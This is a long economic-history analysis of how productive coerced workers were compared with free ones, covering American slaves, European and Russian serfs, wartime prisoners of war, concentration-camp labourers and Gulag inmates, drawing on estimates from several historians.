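Cotton picking seems a better place to look for withheld effort, because planters weighed each person's cotton at the end of the day. Using records of these weights, Olmstead and Rhode found that the average daily amount per picker roughly quadrupled between 1801 and 1862.

The historian Edward Baptist, in *The Half Has Never Been Told* (2014), attributed the increase in cotton picked per worker to torture. In his account, owners gave each picker a quota, whipped those who fell short and raised the quota once people met it. Olmstead and Rhode credited new varieties of cotton that were easier to pick, especially those bred from Mexican seed.

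Owners certainly used quotas and whips in this way. Hornbeck and Logan retell a passage from the 1849 narrative of Henry Bibb, who had escaped from slavery, in which an owner offered prizes for the most cotton picked, noted how much each person could pick, and later punished anyone who picked less. This is a cruel form of the ratchet effect, and people who had been through it had good reason to pick slowly at the next contest.

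But it is hard to believe that violence caused a fourfold increase. Pickers in 1801 would have had to be holding back three-quarters of what they could pick, even though their owners could already whip them. Output per worker also rose fastest in the New South, where the new cotton varieties spread most successfully. Baptist could answer that western planters were also especially brutal, so the regional pattern doesn't settle the matter, but better seed is the more plausible explanation for a change of this size. Force does help explain why slaves brought in more cotton once picking became easier, when a free family could have taken part of the gain as shorter days.

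### Output and aggregate surplus

Most of this debate is about output, but Hornbeck and Logan look at aggregate surplus, which counts the costs borne by the enslaved, and argue that slavery reduced it. They compare what labor cost the owner (r) with the cost to the enslaved person (c), both per enslaved person per year and averaged over adults and children. The owner's cost, r, includes about $30 in food, clothing and other consumption, plus $30 that the owner kept and that buyers paid for in the price of a slave. In their model, freeing one person raises aggregate surplus by c − r.

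With r at $60, everything depends on c, and they price it in three ways.

| Basis for the cost | Cost per person, c | c − r | Gain as a share of 1860 GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage premium for gang work | $100 | $40 | 4% |
| The premium plus time outside work | $180 | $120 | 12% |
| Value of a statistical life | $420 | $360 | 35% |

The $100 comes from the labor market after the war. A free person's farm labor earned about $40 a year, and planters who wanted freed people to keep working in gangs had to consider paying roughly two and a half times that. Even this premium was usually not enough, and gang contracts were rare.

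Hornbeck and Logan reach $180 by adding another $80 because owners controlled people's lives around the clock. They value the hours outside work at twice the ordinary labor income of $40.

The $420 comes from research on how much extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs. If a worker will accept a 1 percent higher chance of dying in a year for 150 percent more pay, economists put the value of a statistical life at 150 times annual income. For someone earning $40 a year, that is $6,000, or $420 a year at 7 percent interest. Multiplying the $360 difference by 4 million enslaved people gives $1.44 billion, compared with a US GDP of $4.17 billion.

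The highest estimate depends heavily on the multiplier. Economists commonly find values between 100 and 200 times income, which give gains of 21 to 48 percent of GDP. People's attitudes to small risks of death may also be a poor guide to the cost of enslavement. Hornbeck and Logan reply that enslaved people often did risk death to escape, and that some described slavery as worse than dying. The lowest estimate does not rely on this comparison, but it covers only the harder work and leaves out whippings and the sale of children.

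Hornbeck and Logan's estimate of the gain from emancipation hardly depends on how productive enslaved people were. They assume that an enslaved person produced 50 percent more than she would have in freedom ($60 against $40), which they place at the upper end of existing estimates. If she had produced only $50 under slavery, with the cost to the enslaved unchanged, the estimated gain would rise by about 1 percent of GDP.

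Output fell in their model after emancipation in 1865. The gain worth a third of GDP was the end of suffering that no accounts had recorded, not a rise in measured output. An owner had no financial reason to care about that suffering. At the highest estimate, he imposed $420 of costs on a person each year to keep $30, and he still profited. For the whole system to break even at that cost, the average enslaved person would have had to sell for $5,600, compared with an actual average of about $750 in 1860.

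### A model of the economy without slavery

Allen, Chen and Naidu (2025), in *The Economic Geography of American Slavery*, ask what the US economy of 1860 would have looked like if enslaved people had been free. They combine census records on nearly every free and enslaved worker with county data on wages and output. They then build a model in which free people choose how much to work, in which sector and where, while slaveholders make these choices for enslaved people to maximize profit. The model treats free and enslaved people as identical in all other respects.

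If enslaved people could decide how much to work, but owners still took most of their earnings, GDP would be 0.9 percent lower than under slavery. If they also kept their full earnings, GDP would be 6.5 percent higher, because they would choose to work more. If they could also change jobs and move within the South, the gain would fall to 3.4 percent, as people left productive but unhealthy cotton districts. If they could move anywhere in the country, GDP would be 9.1 percent higher. Southern agriculture would shrink by 29 percent, while manufacturing nationwide would grow by 27 percent.

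The 9.1 percent therefore depends on migration. In the model, 69 percent of freed people move to the North, but most actually stayed in the South for decades. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that Black migration after the war did not match their prediction well, and suggest that violence, restrictive laws and family ties kept people in the South.

Hornbeck and Logan compare a slave's farm labor with a free person's, so they calculate that output fell after emancipation. Allen and colleagues also find a large fall in output on southern farms, but the people who leave produce more elsewhere. Both papers imply that slavery made people work more than they wanted to. In the model, owners extracted 37 percent more labor than the same people would have supplied at full pay. Ending this coercion would reduce their labor by 27 percent, close to the rough figure of 30 percent based on Ransom and Sutch's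 estimates of hours worked.

### The army forts

One input to the model is the share of the value of their work that enslaved people received. Allen and colleagues estimate it from the records of US Army forts, which hired free workers and rented slaves from their owners, often for the same job. Comparing nearly 15,000 workers at 37 forts, they find that the army paid owners 18.1 percent less for a slave than it paid a free worker in the same occupation at the same fort.

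Allen and colleagues think the army paid less to hire slaves because it deducted the cost of their food and shelter, which free workers had to buy out of their wages. If so, the fort spent as much on a slave as on a free man, with the slave receiving 18 percent of the value of his labor in food and shelter and his owner taking the other 82 percent. The lower price could instead mean that quartermasters expected less work from slaves.

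The size of the deduction is plausible. An army engineer at Key West paid owners $20 a month for his first slave laborers. If that was 18.1 percent less than a free man's wage, the free man earned about $24.40, and the $4.40 difference would have to cover a month of rations, a bunk and some medical care. Contracts under which both free and enslaved workers received rations are a better test. Once Allen and colleagues account for the number of rations in them, the difference in pay disappears.

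This is fairly strong evidence that hired slaves did not do much less work than the free men beside them. If the army in fact spent nothing on their keep, the whole 18 percent could reflect lower expected output. If keep cost 10 percent of a free man's wage, lower effort, worse health or less skill would have to explain the remaining 8 percent or so.

But equal spending does not prove equal work, because army officers were not spending their own money and may have paid customary rates. The free workers are also a lenient standard, since men on monthly wages could withhold effort too. Owners may have rented out their more reliable slaves, and few of the forts' jobs were in farming. Some hired slaves also received small rewards that field hands lacked. Frederick Douglass, whose owner hired him out as a ship caulker in Baltimore, recalled that when he brought home six dollars, his owner sometimes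 gave him six cents back as encouragement.

### Holding back below the forced level

In Allen and colleagues' model, the owner chooses how much labor a slave supplies and gets that amount. If a field hand deliberately works slowly, this can appear in the model only as less effective coercion by the owner. Fogel and Engerman's index does not measure effort separately either.

Hofler and Folland come closest to doing so. They use a stochastic frontier, which estimates the most revenue that a farm could obtain from its inputs and then how far each farm falls below it:

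ln Q = ln f(L, K, T) + v − u

Here f is the frontier, v is luck, which can be good or bad, and u is a shortfall that is never negative. The method can separate luck from the shortfall because luck scatters farms evenly around the frontier, whereas the shortfall only pulls them below it. Hofler and Folland found that large slave farms had a higher frontier than small ones but fell further below it. They explain both differences by arguing that gangs made higher output possible but were so hateful that people shirked and resisted more.

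The finding fits the rest of the evidence well, since plantation workers could have produced more than free farmers while holding back more than slaves on small farms. But u includes bad management and any output missing from the census as well as shirking. Fogel and Engerman suspected that the largest western plantations had more of this missing output than other farms, because their workers spent time clearing land and making goods for use on the plantation. Those farms would appear to fall short when their workers were only doing this other work. The frontier also comes from the best farms in the data, so u would not capture effort that slaves withheld on every plantation, even the best ones.

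Comparing the same people's output under different rewards would be more informative. Louisiana law entitled slaves to payment for Sunday work, so a plantation book that listed each person's picking on paid Sundays and unpaid weekdays would allow this comparison. Fatigue would reduce picking on a seventh day of work, so any increase on Sundays would understate the effort they held back during the week.

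## How much less did serfs produce when they worked for their lords?

Serfs who owed labor probably did less in a day on the lord's land than hired workers did, but few people measured the difference. The best large-scale evidence comes from Russia, where the abolition of serfdom in 1861 raised grain yields by about 15 percent in an average province. That estimate covers all serfs, including those who paid rent instead of working in the lord's fields.

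Labor dues should allow an unusually direct comparison. A serf who plowed the lord's field on Monday and his own strip on Thursday had the same skills on both days, had eaten about as well, and often used the same plow. If he did worse work on the lord's field, hunger and lack of skill can't explain it. Comparisons of prisoners with regular miners, or of slaves with free farmers, never hold so much constant.

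The household, rather than a particular person, usually owed the labor. A family that had to send a worker and a horse could send a teenage son and the older horse, and the lord would get less plowing even if the boy did his best. The family would be withholding effort, but a historian might attribute the loss to weak workers and poor equipment. Lords could also demand the labor they were owed on days with good weather, which raised output on their own land and lowered it on the serfs' strips.

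The ratchet effect may have led serfs to hold back on their own land too, since Russian landlords could raise dues almost at will. If serfs worked at 70 percent of capacity for the lord and 85 percent for themselves, a comparison of the two fields would put their effort for the lord at 82 percent of capacity (70/85) instead of 70.

### Hired and customary workers in England

Some written accounts from medieval English estates list the work of hired men separately from that of "customary" workers, the tenants who owed labor. An account published by the British Agricultural History Society gives separate figures for the barley threshed by customary workers, by full-time farm servants and by hired men who earned 1 bushel for every 22 they threshed. Historians can calculate each group's output per day if they also know how many days it worked.

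*The Productivity of Hired and Customary Labour* (Stone 1997) compares hired workers with tenants doing labor services at Wisbech Barton, a manor in the Cambridgeshire fens, in the fourteenth century. The hired workers produced more per person, according to the summary of Stone's argument in *Famuli labour on English demesnes*. The comparison is close to ideal because both groups were local people doing farm work they knew well, but it covers only one manor.

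The size of such a gap depends on what counts as a day in the accounts. Many manors defined a customary "work" as a fixed task, and the tenant could go home once he finished it. In an invented example, hired men thresh 0.6 quarters of barley a day and customary tenants thresh 0.4 quarters per work, so the tenants appear to be only 67% as productive. But if they finish in two-thirds of a day, they are threshing just as fast as the hired men. The lord still gets less barley per work, but only because custom has set a small task.

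Hired men on piece rates, like the threshers in the published account, are also a demanding standard. The Black Death, which reached England in 1348, killed so many people that a dismissed laborer could easily find another employer, so hired men had less reason to fear being caught idling. A narrower gap between hired and customary workers after 1348 would therefore not show that the tenants were working harder, because the hired men may have slowed down.

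By the end of the thirteenth century, most English lords no longer depended much on coerced labor. Campbell, in *English Seigniorial Agriculture, 1250–1450*, suggests that labor services may have accounted for as little as 8 percent of production on the lords' own farms. He writes that tenants performed them "presumably, indifferently", which he infers rather than measures. He also notes that lords increasingly replaced customary workers with hired ones, who were better motivated and needed less supervision. Lords who paid for labor they could have demanded must have thought hired workers were considerably better.

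### Labor dues in the Habsburg lands

Peasants in the Habsburg lands owed their lords labor, called *robota*, until 1848. According to *A fight against excessive obligatory labour at the Gfohl dominion* (2018), an Austrian law of 1774 capped this labor at 104 days a year for larger holdings, or about two days a week. Some smallholders owed only 52 or 26 days. Because of the cap, a lord could not legally make up for slow work by demanding more days.

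Much of the testimony that *robota* was unproductive came from people who wanted to abolish it. The Austrian economists Joseph von Sonnenfels and Joseph Kudler argued that forced labor was bad for farming. In Hungary, a minority of liberal aristocrats, wealthy middle nobles and landless intellectuals of noble birth pushed for reform between 1832 and 1847, as Jarmy explains in a thesis on the end of Hungarian serfdom. These reformers had a reason to exaggerate how unproductive *robota* was, because other nobles would give it up more readily if they believed it was nearly worthless. Landowners who expected compensation for lost dues had a reason to overstate its value, because they could then ask for more money.

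Russian writers who advised landowners also complained about slack work. One handbook from 1839 gave fifteen reasons for poor harvests, six of which concerned serfs' low effort. Its readers would rather have blamed their serfs than their own management. But reformers and landowners' advisers wanted different things and still agreed that serfs worked badly, so they were probably right, though their agreement doesn't help us estimate how much output was lost.

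The end of *robota* had no obvious effect on the Habsburg economy. Cvrcek, in *Was the Industrial Revolution censored in Austria before 1848?*, searched 259 series of economic, social and cultural data from 1815 to 1875 for sudden changes in trend. The series for economic activity show no break between 1848 and 1851. Cvrcek also cites the economic historian David Good, who thought that abolishing *robota* brought at most a one-off gain.

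These results limit how much *robota* can have damaged the whole economy, but serfs could still have worked very slowly on the days they owed. Suppose that *robota* made up 10 percent of all farm work and that serfs did half as much on those days as they could have. If they then started working at full effort, the effective supply of farm labor would rise by about 5 percent. With the labor weight of 0.58 from the American studies, farm output would rise by only 3 percent. A good or bad harvest could easily hide a change of that size.

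### The Russian emancipation of 1861

*The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom* (Markevich and Zhuravskaya 2018) uses provincial data from before and after the reform to compare Russian provinces where most farm workers were serfs with provinces that relied mainly on free labor. Most of the legally free peasants lived on state land and owed fixed taxes and rents. In 1858, serfs made up an average of 45 percent of the rural population across provinces, with 83 percent in Mogilev, in what is now Belarus, and 0.1 percent in Arkhangelsk, in the far north.

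A draft of the same paper, Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2017), sets out the method, which is difference-in-differences, as in Jopp's study of the Ruhr mines. It uses data on 46 European provinces and an equation of this form:

outcome = α × (share of serfs in 1858 × after 1861) + province effect + year effect + province trend + controls + error

"After 1861" equals 1 from 1861 onward and 0 before. The province effects account for lasting local differences, the year effects account for nationwide events, and the trend lets each province grow at its own rate. α is then the extra gain in a province where everyone had been a serf compared with one that had no serfs.

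Provinces with many serfs might have improved even without emancipation, but Markevich and Zhuravskaya found no sign of this in the years before 1861. They also found a gain when they used only the differences in serfdom that resulted from Catherine the Great's confiscation of Church estates in 1764. Catherine turned the serfs on these estates into state peasants. The crown was less likely to give this land to nobles than to give them other state land, so provinces where monasteries had owned many serfs had fewer private serfs a century later. Monasteries had acquired most of their land before serfdom existed, so their choice of land probably did not affect how farming changed in 1861.

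The estimates changed as the research developed. The first column in the table comes from a World Economic Forum summary (2015). The last column takes its grain estimate from *New Russian Economic History*, a survey by Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich, and its other figures from *This land is my land* (2018), the American Economic Association's account of the published article.

| Effect of abolishing serfdom | 2015 summary | 2017 draft | Published article |
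|---|---|---|---|
| Grain yield, average province | +10% | +16.5% | +15.3% |
| Industrial output | not given | +39% to +48% | +37% |
| Height of former serfs | not given | +1.35 cm | +0.78 cm |

Every version shows a gain, but its size is less certain. The estimate for height fell by more than 40 percent between the draft and publication. The draft also has a much higher estimate for industry, a threefold increase, which relies on the church lands and data for only eight separate years.

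Grain yield here means the number of grains harvested for each grain sown, which averaged 3.5 in 1858. Since one of those grains was needed as seed, a 15.3 percent higher yield left about 21 percent more to eat or sell.

Serfs made up less than half of the rural population in the average province, so the change on their own farms must have been larger than the provincial average. If the whole gain came from them, their yields rose by about 34 percent (15.3/0.45). By this rough calculation, serfs had been getting about three-quarters of the grain they would later get from the same seed. No one recorded how much labor went into the grain, so this ratio is not relative productivity as defined for the other labor systems. Provincial averages also can't show whether serfs did worse on the lord's fields than on their own.

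The gain for the whole country is harder to believe. According to the American Economic Association's account, abolishing serfdom raised Russia's GDP by 17.7 percent. Yet Zhuravskaya and colleagues report that GDP per person did not rise substantially in the first three decades after 1861. The method behind the 17.7 percent estimate can only show that provinces with many serfs gained relative to the others, and part of that gain may have come at the others' expense. Allen and colleagues similarly call the Russian result a partial-equilibrium calculation, meaning that it leaves out how changes in one place affect prices and wages elsewhere. The survey by Zhuravskaya and colleagues is not an independent check, since two of its three authors made the original estimate.

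### What the land reform took away

Emancipation gave serfs personal freedom and fixed what they owed for the use of land. In the land reform that followed over about twenty years, peasant communes bought the land from the lords, mostly with state loans. Markevich and Zhuravskaya could separate the effects of emancipation from those of the land reform because the purchases happened at different times in different provinces.

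Their 2017 draft estimates that emancipation alone raised yields in an average province by 35 percent of the 1858 level, and that the completed land reform lowered them by 15 percent. The draft attributes the loss to repartition communes, which could periodically redistribute land among households. A peasant who manured his strip well might lose it to a neighbor. Where families kept the same land permanently, the reform did not measurably reduce yields.

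The estimate of this loss depends on an assumption about nobles' debts. Nobles who had mortgaged their estates tended to delay the sale, because rents from the peasants exceeded the interest on their mortgages. Markevich and Zhuravskaya therefore used debt to predict when each province would carry out the reform. This method works only if indebted provinces did not differ in other ways that affected harvests. Without the debt data, the estimated loss is smaller and statistically insignificant.

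### Effort, mobility or investment?

Harder work probably explains less of the gain in industry than of the gain in grain. Freed peasants could move to factories more easily, although their communes still restricted travel. Those who had already made goods for sale as serfs also had less reason to hide their earnings. The data cannot separate these causes.

The increase in height is poor evidence that peasants worked harder after emancipation. Army records show that men born to serf families after 1861 grew taller than earlier cohorts, probably because they were better fed in the womb and as small children. But peasants could eat more without producing more if the lord took less. Zhuravskaya and colleagues think some income shifted from lords to former serfs, since heights rose while GDP per person stagnated.

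Investment probably doesn't explain the rise in grain yields. Historians agree that farm tools and machines hardly improved until the end of the century, and Markevich and Zhuravskaya found no effect on the area under cultivation. The working days needed per unit of land stayed roughly constant between the 1850s and 1890s. If yields rose without better tools or more days per field, peasants were probably working more carefully.

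The timing partly supports this. Peasants could work harder as soon as the law fixed their dues, and three-quarters of the effect appeared within the first decade, according to the American Economic Association. However, in the 2017 draft the effect after twenty years was three times as large as after five. If the effect came only from harder work, it should have appeared faster, unless peasants took some years to trust that the lord could no longer raise their dues.

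Markevich and Zhuravskaya had no data on effort, so they looked for places where emancipation should have made little difference to it. Some lords had kept dues fixed for years, so their serfs already had a reason to work hard. After 1861, lords and peasants on these estates usually agreed more easily on the new charters that set the rent, while elsewhere officials often had to impose them. Yields rose clearly in the 25 provinces where fewer than about half of the serfs had agreed to their charters, but not in the others. This is the best evidence that fear of higher dues had held output down, but it is indirect, because peasants may also have signed more readily where land was plentiful or the lord was lenient.

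Former serfs also responded more to weather and prices when they chose what to plant and sell. This suggests that they used better judgment, which a lord would have struggled to obtain by force. But force could sometimes make serfs work, as it did on a Russian estate that the historian Steven Hoch described.

The noble Sheremetev family took the other approach on its Voshchazhnikovo estate. The historian Tracy Dennison found that the family's rules committed it to long-term arrangements with its serfs, many of whom produced for the market. The serfs lived better as a result, and the Sheremetevs collected more rent.

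## How productive were prisoners and deported workers in the world wars and the Gulag?

Prisoners of war in Germany produced from a third to nine-tenths as much as German workers, depending largely on the job and the food. There seems to be no reliable comparison with free workers for the Gulag, because the camps mainly recorded how many prisoners met their output norms, and foremen often inflated the results. Hunger and lack of training could explain most of the shortfall among the worst-treated prisoners. But when Soviet camps offered shorter sentences for more work, many prisoners turned out to have been holding back.

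### Prisoners of war in the Ruhr mines

Germany put about 2.5 million prisoners of war to work during the First World War, according to Spoerer's *Forced Labor in the Third Reich* (2010). The best evidence of what any of them produced is Jopp's study of the Ruhr coalfield. Jopp used administrative records from 1911 to 1920 to follow the same mines before, during and after the war.

His estimate that the average prisoner produced 32 percent as much as the average regular miner makes it easy to calculate the effect on a mine. If prisoners make up 15 percent of the workforce and a regular miner's output is 1, the average output is:

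0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.32 = 0.898

Output per man is about 10 percent lower than it would be with regular miners only.

Jopp attributes 36 percent of the fall in productivity at the average mine with prisoners to the prisoners' presence. If that share held at this mine, output per man would have fallen by about 28 percent in total (10.2/0.36), mostly for other reasons. The regular miners must also have been producing less than before the war. They too were short of food, and the army had taken many experienced men. A prisoner who dug 32 percent as much as a wartime miner therefore produced an even smaller share of what a prewar miner did.

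A mine could produce more coal in total by adding prisoners, even though its average output per worker fell. If each prisoner dug 32 percent as much as a regular miner, adding 150 prisoners to 850 regular miners was equivalent to adding 48 regular miners, and raised output by 5.6 percent. Whether this was worthwhile depended on the cost of three prisoners compared with one miner. Jopp estimates that prisoners dug 3.9 percent of the coal produced during the war. At 32 percent of a regular miner's output, they must have made up about 11 percent of the workforce.

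Splitting the 32 percent into causes takes some guessing. If a beginner digs 55 percent as much as an experienced miner of equal strength, and hunger leaves him with 75 percent of his capacity, then at full effort he would produce 41 percent as much as a well-fed, experienced miner (0.55 × 0.75). A prisoner at 32 percent would therefore be withholding 22 percent of what he could do. If beginners dig only 45 percent as much, he would be withholding 5 percent. Records of how much German recruits dug in their first months would help narrow this range, because the recruits also lacked training but had less reason to resist.

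Jopp also found that violence was not a powerful incentive. This fits the view that most prisoners could not do much more, since beatings can increase a man's effort but not his strength or skill. It would also fit if the guards could not tell who was shirking, because a man who expects to be beaten either way gains nothing by digging more. Guards may also have been most violent at the mines where output was already lowest, which would hide any effect of the violence.

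### Prisoners of war in Nazi Germany

According to Mark Spoerer, almost 9 million people were doing forced labor in Germany near the end of the Second World War, including 2.2 million prisoners of war. Estimates of these prisoners' productivity rest on weaker evidence than Jopp's. The historian Hans Pfahlmann claimed in 1968 that prisoners of war were 80 percent as productive as German civilians on average, but he did not distinguish between nationalities or years. Christian Streit's work on Soviet prisoners and an earlier book by Spoerer gave separate figures for particular groups. The economic historian Johann Custodis later used such figures to calculate yearly averages.

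| Prisoners of war | Output relative to German civilians | Historian |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled French prisoners on farms | 80 to 90% | Spoerer |
| Soviet prisoners | 45 to 60% | Spoerer, Streit |
| All prisoners, no year given | 80% | Pfahlmann |
| All prisoners, 1942 | 70% | Custodis |
| All prisoners, 1945 | 55% | Custodis |

Custodis calculated his averages by weighting existing estimates of each nationality's output by that nationality's share of the prisoner workforce, so they include any errors in those estimates. The estimates presumably come mainly from reports by employers and officials, which are the least reliable kind of evidence.

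Custodis attributes the decline from 70 to 55 percent mainly to the growing share of Soviet prisoners, but this can't be the whole explanation. By January 1945 almost half of the prisoners at work were Soviet. If they produced 52.5 percent as much as German civilians, the middle of the range, and everyone else still produced 85 percent, the average would have been about 69 percent. For the average to be 55 percent, the other prisoners must have produced only 57 or 58 percent. They included many Italians, whom Germany had interned after Italy's 1943 armistice with the Allies and treated badly. Custodis also mentions starvation, bombing and frequent transfers between jobs, which would have lowered output even if the prisoners were just as willing to work.

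Between 1942 and 1945 Germany also gave several hundred thousand French, Polish and Italian prisoners civilian status, so that the Geneva Convention no longer limited the work Germany could demand of them. If officials chose the better workers, average productivity among the remaining prisoners would have fallen even without anyone slowing down.

The range of 45 to 60 percent for Soviet prisoners is not comparable with Jopp's lower estimate for prisoners in the Ruhr a generation earlier, so it does not show that the Soviet prisoners were more productive despite the Nazis' far worse treatment of them. Jopp's estimate covers only mining, where experience matters a great deal, and it includes any time that regular miners lost in teaching and watching the prisoners. The Soviet range covers many kinds of work, and an employer who judged a prisoner's output would usually have ignored the time that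 German colleagues spent on him.

The difference between French and Soviet prisoners has more to do with food and work than with nationality. Half of the French prisoners worked on farms in 1944, while three-quarters of the Soviet prisoners worked in industry. Farm workers could usually get more to eat, and some farmers treated foreign workers almost as members of the family. The German army let 2 million of its 3.35 million Soviet prisoners starve to death in the first months of the eastern campaign. Hitler decided only in late October 1941 to use them as workers in Germany, so many of the survivors must have been close to starvation when they started work.

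In the four-factor formula, hunger could account for most of the Soviet prisoners' low output. If hunger reduced their capacity to 0.65 of a healthy man's, about the level suggested by the wartime fall in German steelworkers' output, and lack of training multiplied their output by 0.85, they would produce 55 percent at full effort. Their actual output of 52.5 percent would then mean they were withholding only 5 percent of what they could produce. If hunger had reduced their capacity by only a fifth, the same output would mean they were withholding 23 percent.

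A French prisoner on a farm may have withheld more effort than a Soviet prisoner in a factory, even though he produced more. If the French prisoner was healthy and lost only 5 percent through unfamiliarity with the farm, an output of 85 percent would mean that he was withholding about 11 percent. Measured in logarithms, withheld effort would account for two-thirds of his productivity gap, compared with less than a tenth for the Soviet prisoner with a health factor of 0.65. These inputs are guesses, but they show why the size of the gap is a poor guide to resistance, since a starving prisoner has much less strength to withhold than a well-fed one.

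According to Spoerer, German officials eventually recognized that better food and higher wages could raise foreign workers' output more than proportionally. Bliss and Stern's figures may explain the effect of food. A man needs 2,600 Calories a day just to maintain his body. Raising his ration to 3,000, an increase of only 15 percent, lets him do moderate work without losing weight.

Pay may also have mattered. A German or Western European skilled worker earned 40 to 50 marks a week, while Polish and Soviet civilian workers might have only a few marks left after special taxes and deductions. In 1944 the government raised the Soviet civilians' pay to roughly the Polish level and increased their official rations. It is hard to judge from this change how much effort they had been withholding, because they may never have received the extra food. Employers and corrupt kitchen staff could ignore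 the new rules, and survivors hardly mention any improvement.

### Hiring out concentration camp prisoners

Late in the war, about 700,000 of the forced laborers in Germany were concentration camp prisoners. From October 1942, firms paid the state 4 marks a day for each unskilled man or woman and 6 marks for each skilled worker. Spoerer puts these fees at 45 to 65 percent of a German worker's pay.

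Firms also had to house the prisoners and, for factory jobs, train them for several weeks. If firms had bid against one another for prisoners, these costs would suggest that they expected a prisoner to do at least half as much work as a German.

However, the SS fixed the fees, and many firms could not have hired a German at any price. A firm with a profitable arms contract and idle machines could accept a prisoner who produced far less than that. Some firms also wanted prisoners to build tunnels to protect their machinery from bombing, so that they would still have it after the war. The fees are therefore only a very rough guide to what the prisoners produced.

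The fees also did not account for prisoners being worn out by the work. At Auschwitz-Monowitz, the chemical company I.G. Farben used prisoners to build a synthetic rubber and fuel plant. It got the SS to agree that no more than 5 percent of them could be absent through illness. The company did not have to pay for a sick prisoner after 21 days, and the SS took sick prisoners back to Auschwitz and replaced them. Of the roughly 35,000 prisoners used at the site, between 23,000 and 30,000 died.

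Prisoners in the camps did as little work as they could to save their strength. Spoerer writes that forcing all of them to work harder would have taken far more guards. In 1942, I.G. Farben's managers at Monowitz instead proposed a bonus scheme they called "women, chow, freedom". Oswald Pohl, who ran the SS office in charge of the camps, issued a decree in May 1943 that promised productive prisoners extra food and brothel visits but ruled out release.

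The scheme at Monowitz paid its bonuses in camp money. Prisoners could spend it on toothpowder, stationery and cigarette papers, or at the camp brothel, which many refused to visit, but they could not buy food with it. Output did not rise as the company had hoped, and other chemical firms in the region had the same experience. Late in 1944 these firms' representatives openly acknowledged that output depended on food rather than money, and decided to feed prisoners according to performance. This would have kept fitter prisoners alive at the expense of weaker ones, but the Red Army liberated Auschwitz soon afterward.

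The prisoners may have been withholding effort even though the bonus failed. Without extra food, they would have lost weight by working harder, and toothpowder was not worth that. Some could probably have worked harder for a day or a week, but they would have died sooner. A food bonus would have been a better test, although it would also have made the prisoners stronger.

### Prisoners of war in Britain

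In *The Enemy on the Farm* (2014), Custodis estimates that German and Italian prisoners in British hands worked almost 200 million man-days for the British economy, mostly in agriculture and mostly after the war. That is equivalent to about 670,000 people working for a year of 300 days. At the peak, the prisoners contributed 1 percent of GDP. In Canada, the revenue from German prisoners' work almost exceeded its cost.

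Custodis concludes that unskilled and unwilling enemy prisoners became compliant and productive workers. This contrasts sharply with the Soviet prisoners in Germany, but a share of GDP doesn't show how productive each prisoner was, since many slow workers can produce as much as fewer fast ones. The British case also doesn't isolate the effect of better treatment. Farm work is easier to learn than coal mining, and some prisoners had years to learn it. After May 1945, German prisoners also had one less reason to hold back, because their work no longer helped to defeat their own country.

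These prisoners were decently fed and gaining experience, so their health and skill factors were probably not far from 1. If their output rose as Custodis describes, some of the increase probably came from greater willingness to work, particularly after the war.

### Comparing prisoners with free workers in the Gulag

The Soviet leadership hoped that close supervision would make prisoners as productive as free workers, according to Gregory's *An Introduction to the Economics of the Gulag*. The interior ministry, which ran the camps, seems to have stopped believing this. Khlevnyuk writes in *The Economy of the OGPU, NKVD and MVD of the USSR, 1930-1953* that after the war the authorities increasingly preferred relatively free workers, because they were more productive and needed less guarding. In the first half of 1950, free workers made up 39 percent of the workforce in the ministry's own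 production and construction.

Neither historian gives a figure for a prisoner's output relative to a free worker's. Comparing output per head would be misleading because the two groups did different jobs. In the ministry's labor plan for 1950, 62 percent of free workers were in industry, compared with 39 percent of prisoners. Most of the other prisoners worked in construction, often in remote and very cold places.

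Measured productivity also depends on whether prisoners who did not work are counted. According to official figures, only 65 to 70 percent of camp inmates worked in production in 1942 to 1944, while about 20 percent were sick. Working prisoners officially had 12-hour days and at most two days off a month. In a hypothetical example, a working prisoner produces 75 percent as much per day as a free worker but works 12 hours to the free worker's 10, and only two-thirds of prisoners work. Relative productivity is then 75 percent per worker per day, about 63 percent per hour worked and 50 percent per inmate per day.

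Counting guards lowers the figure again. Gregory's data show 5.6 guards per 100 inmates in 1941 and 10.2 in 1953. If all the 1953 guards had been free people who could have done other work, counting them as labor would have reduced output per person by 9 percent (1 − 100/110.2). The true reduction was smaller because many guards were prisoners.

The best comparison would follow the same people from captivity into free employment. In January 1951 the Soviet interior minister asked permission to release 6,000 prisoners early and employ them as free workers at two hydroelectric projects, which lacked people who could operate machinery. If the projects recorded these workers' output before and after their release, historians could see how much freedom and better pay changed it. The workers' skills would have stayed the same, although their health might have improved.

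### Padded reports and wasted work

The camps' own reports are a poor substitute for such a comparison, because both prisoners and their bosses padded them. Khlevnyuk explains that the secrecy of the camp economy encouraged false figures, and that the ministry paid for many construction projects according to what they spent, without designs or cost estimates. With no budget to exceed, a manager on such a project could report excavation that nobody had done.

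If a crew does 85 percent of its norm and the foreman writes 100, the report overstates output by 18 percent. The hidden shortfall could come from exhausted men or from healthy men withholding effort. Some false reports may also have raised later output, because they brought the crew full rations and so left the men stronger the next day than accurate reports would have.

Gold output is harder to falsify than the volume of earth moved, but it is no better as a measure of effort. At Dalstroi, the organization that ran the mines and camps around the Kolyma River in the Far East, each cubic meter of washed sand contained 19 to 27 grams of gold in 1935 to 1938. By 1946 and 1947 it contained 7 grams, because managers had exploited the richest deposits first. A crew that washed as much sand as before would have produced 63 to 74 percent less gold, so a historian who divided gold output by the number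 of prisoners could easily mistake the decline for a collapse in effort.

Bad planning wasted labor on an even larger scale. The White Sea Canal, which more than 100,000 prisoners built in two years, operated at 44 percent of capacity in 1940 and 20 percent in 1950. After the war, the government spent 3.3 billion rubles on an Arctic railroad that it never finished. Even if the builders had worked as hard as free laborers, these projects would have added little of value to the economy. NKVD (interior ministry) documents also often record complaints that camps assigned skilled people to heavy manual work. These losses fall under the organization and job-match factors, and they may well have exceeded the loss from withheld effort.

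### Shorter sentences for more work

The clearest evidence that Gulag prisoners could have done more comes from workday credits, which shortened a prisoner's sentence if he met his norm. Ertz (2003), in *Trading Effort for Freedom*, traces their use in the camps to the early 1930s. Officials relied on them heavily during the construction of the White Sea Canal, then introduced them in nearly all camps. In some camps, criminal gangs got credits without doing much work while diligent prisoners got none, and the Gulag's leaders issued orders in 1933 and 1934 to stop this.

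Lavrenty Beria, the new head of the NKVD, abolished the credits in 1939, so prisoners had to serve their full terms. The government instead promised good workers better food and housing and increased the punishments for shirking. The camps had already used these rewards, and Khlevnyuk regards the credits as the camps' most effective incentive. After the war, Gulag officials complained that the remaining incentives were inadequate, and they gradually got the credits back. By the beginning of 1950, credits were available in camps holding 27 percent of prisoners, and by late 1954 in practically all camps.

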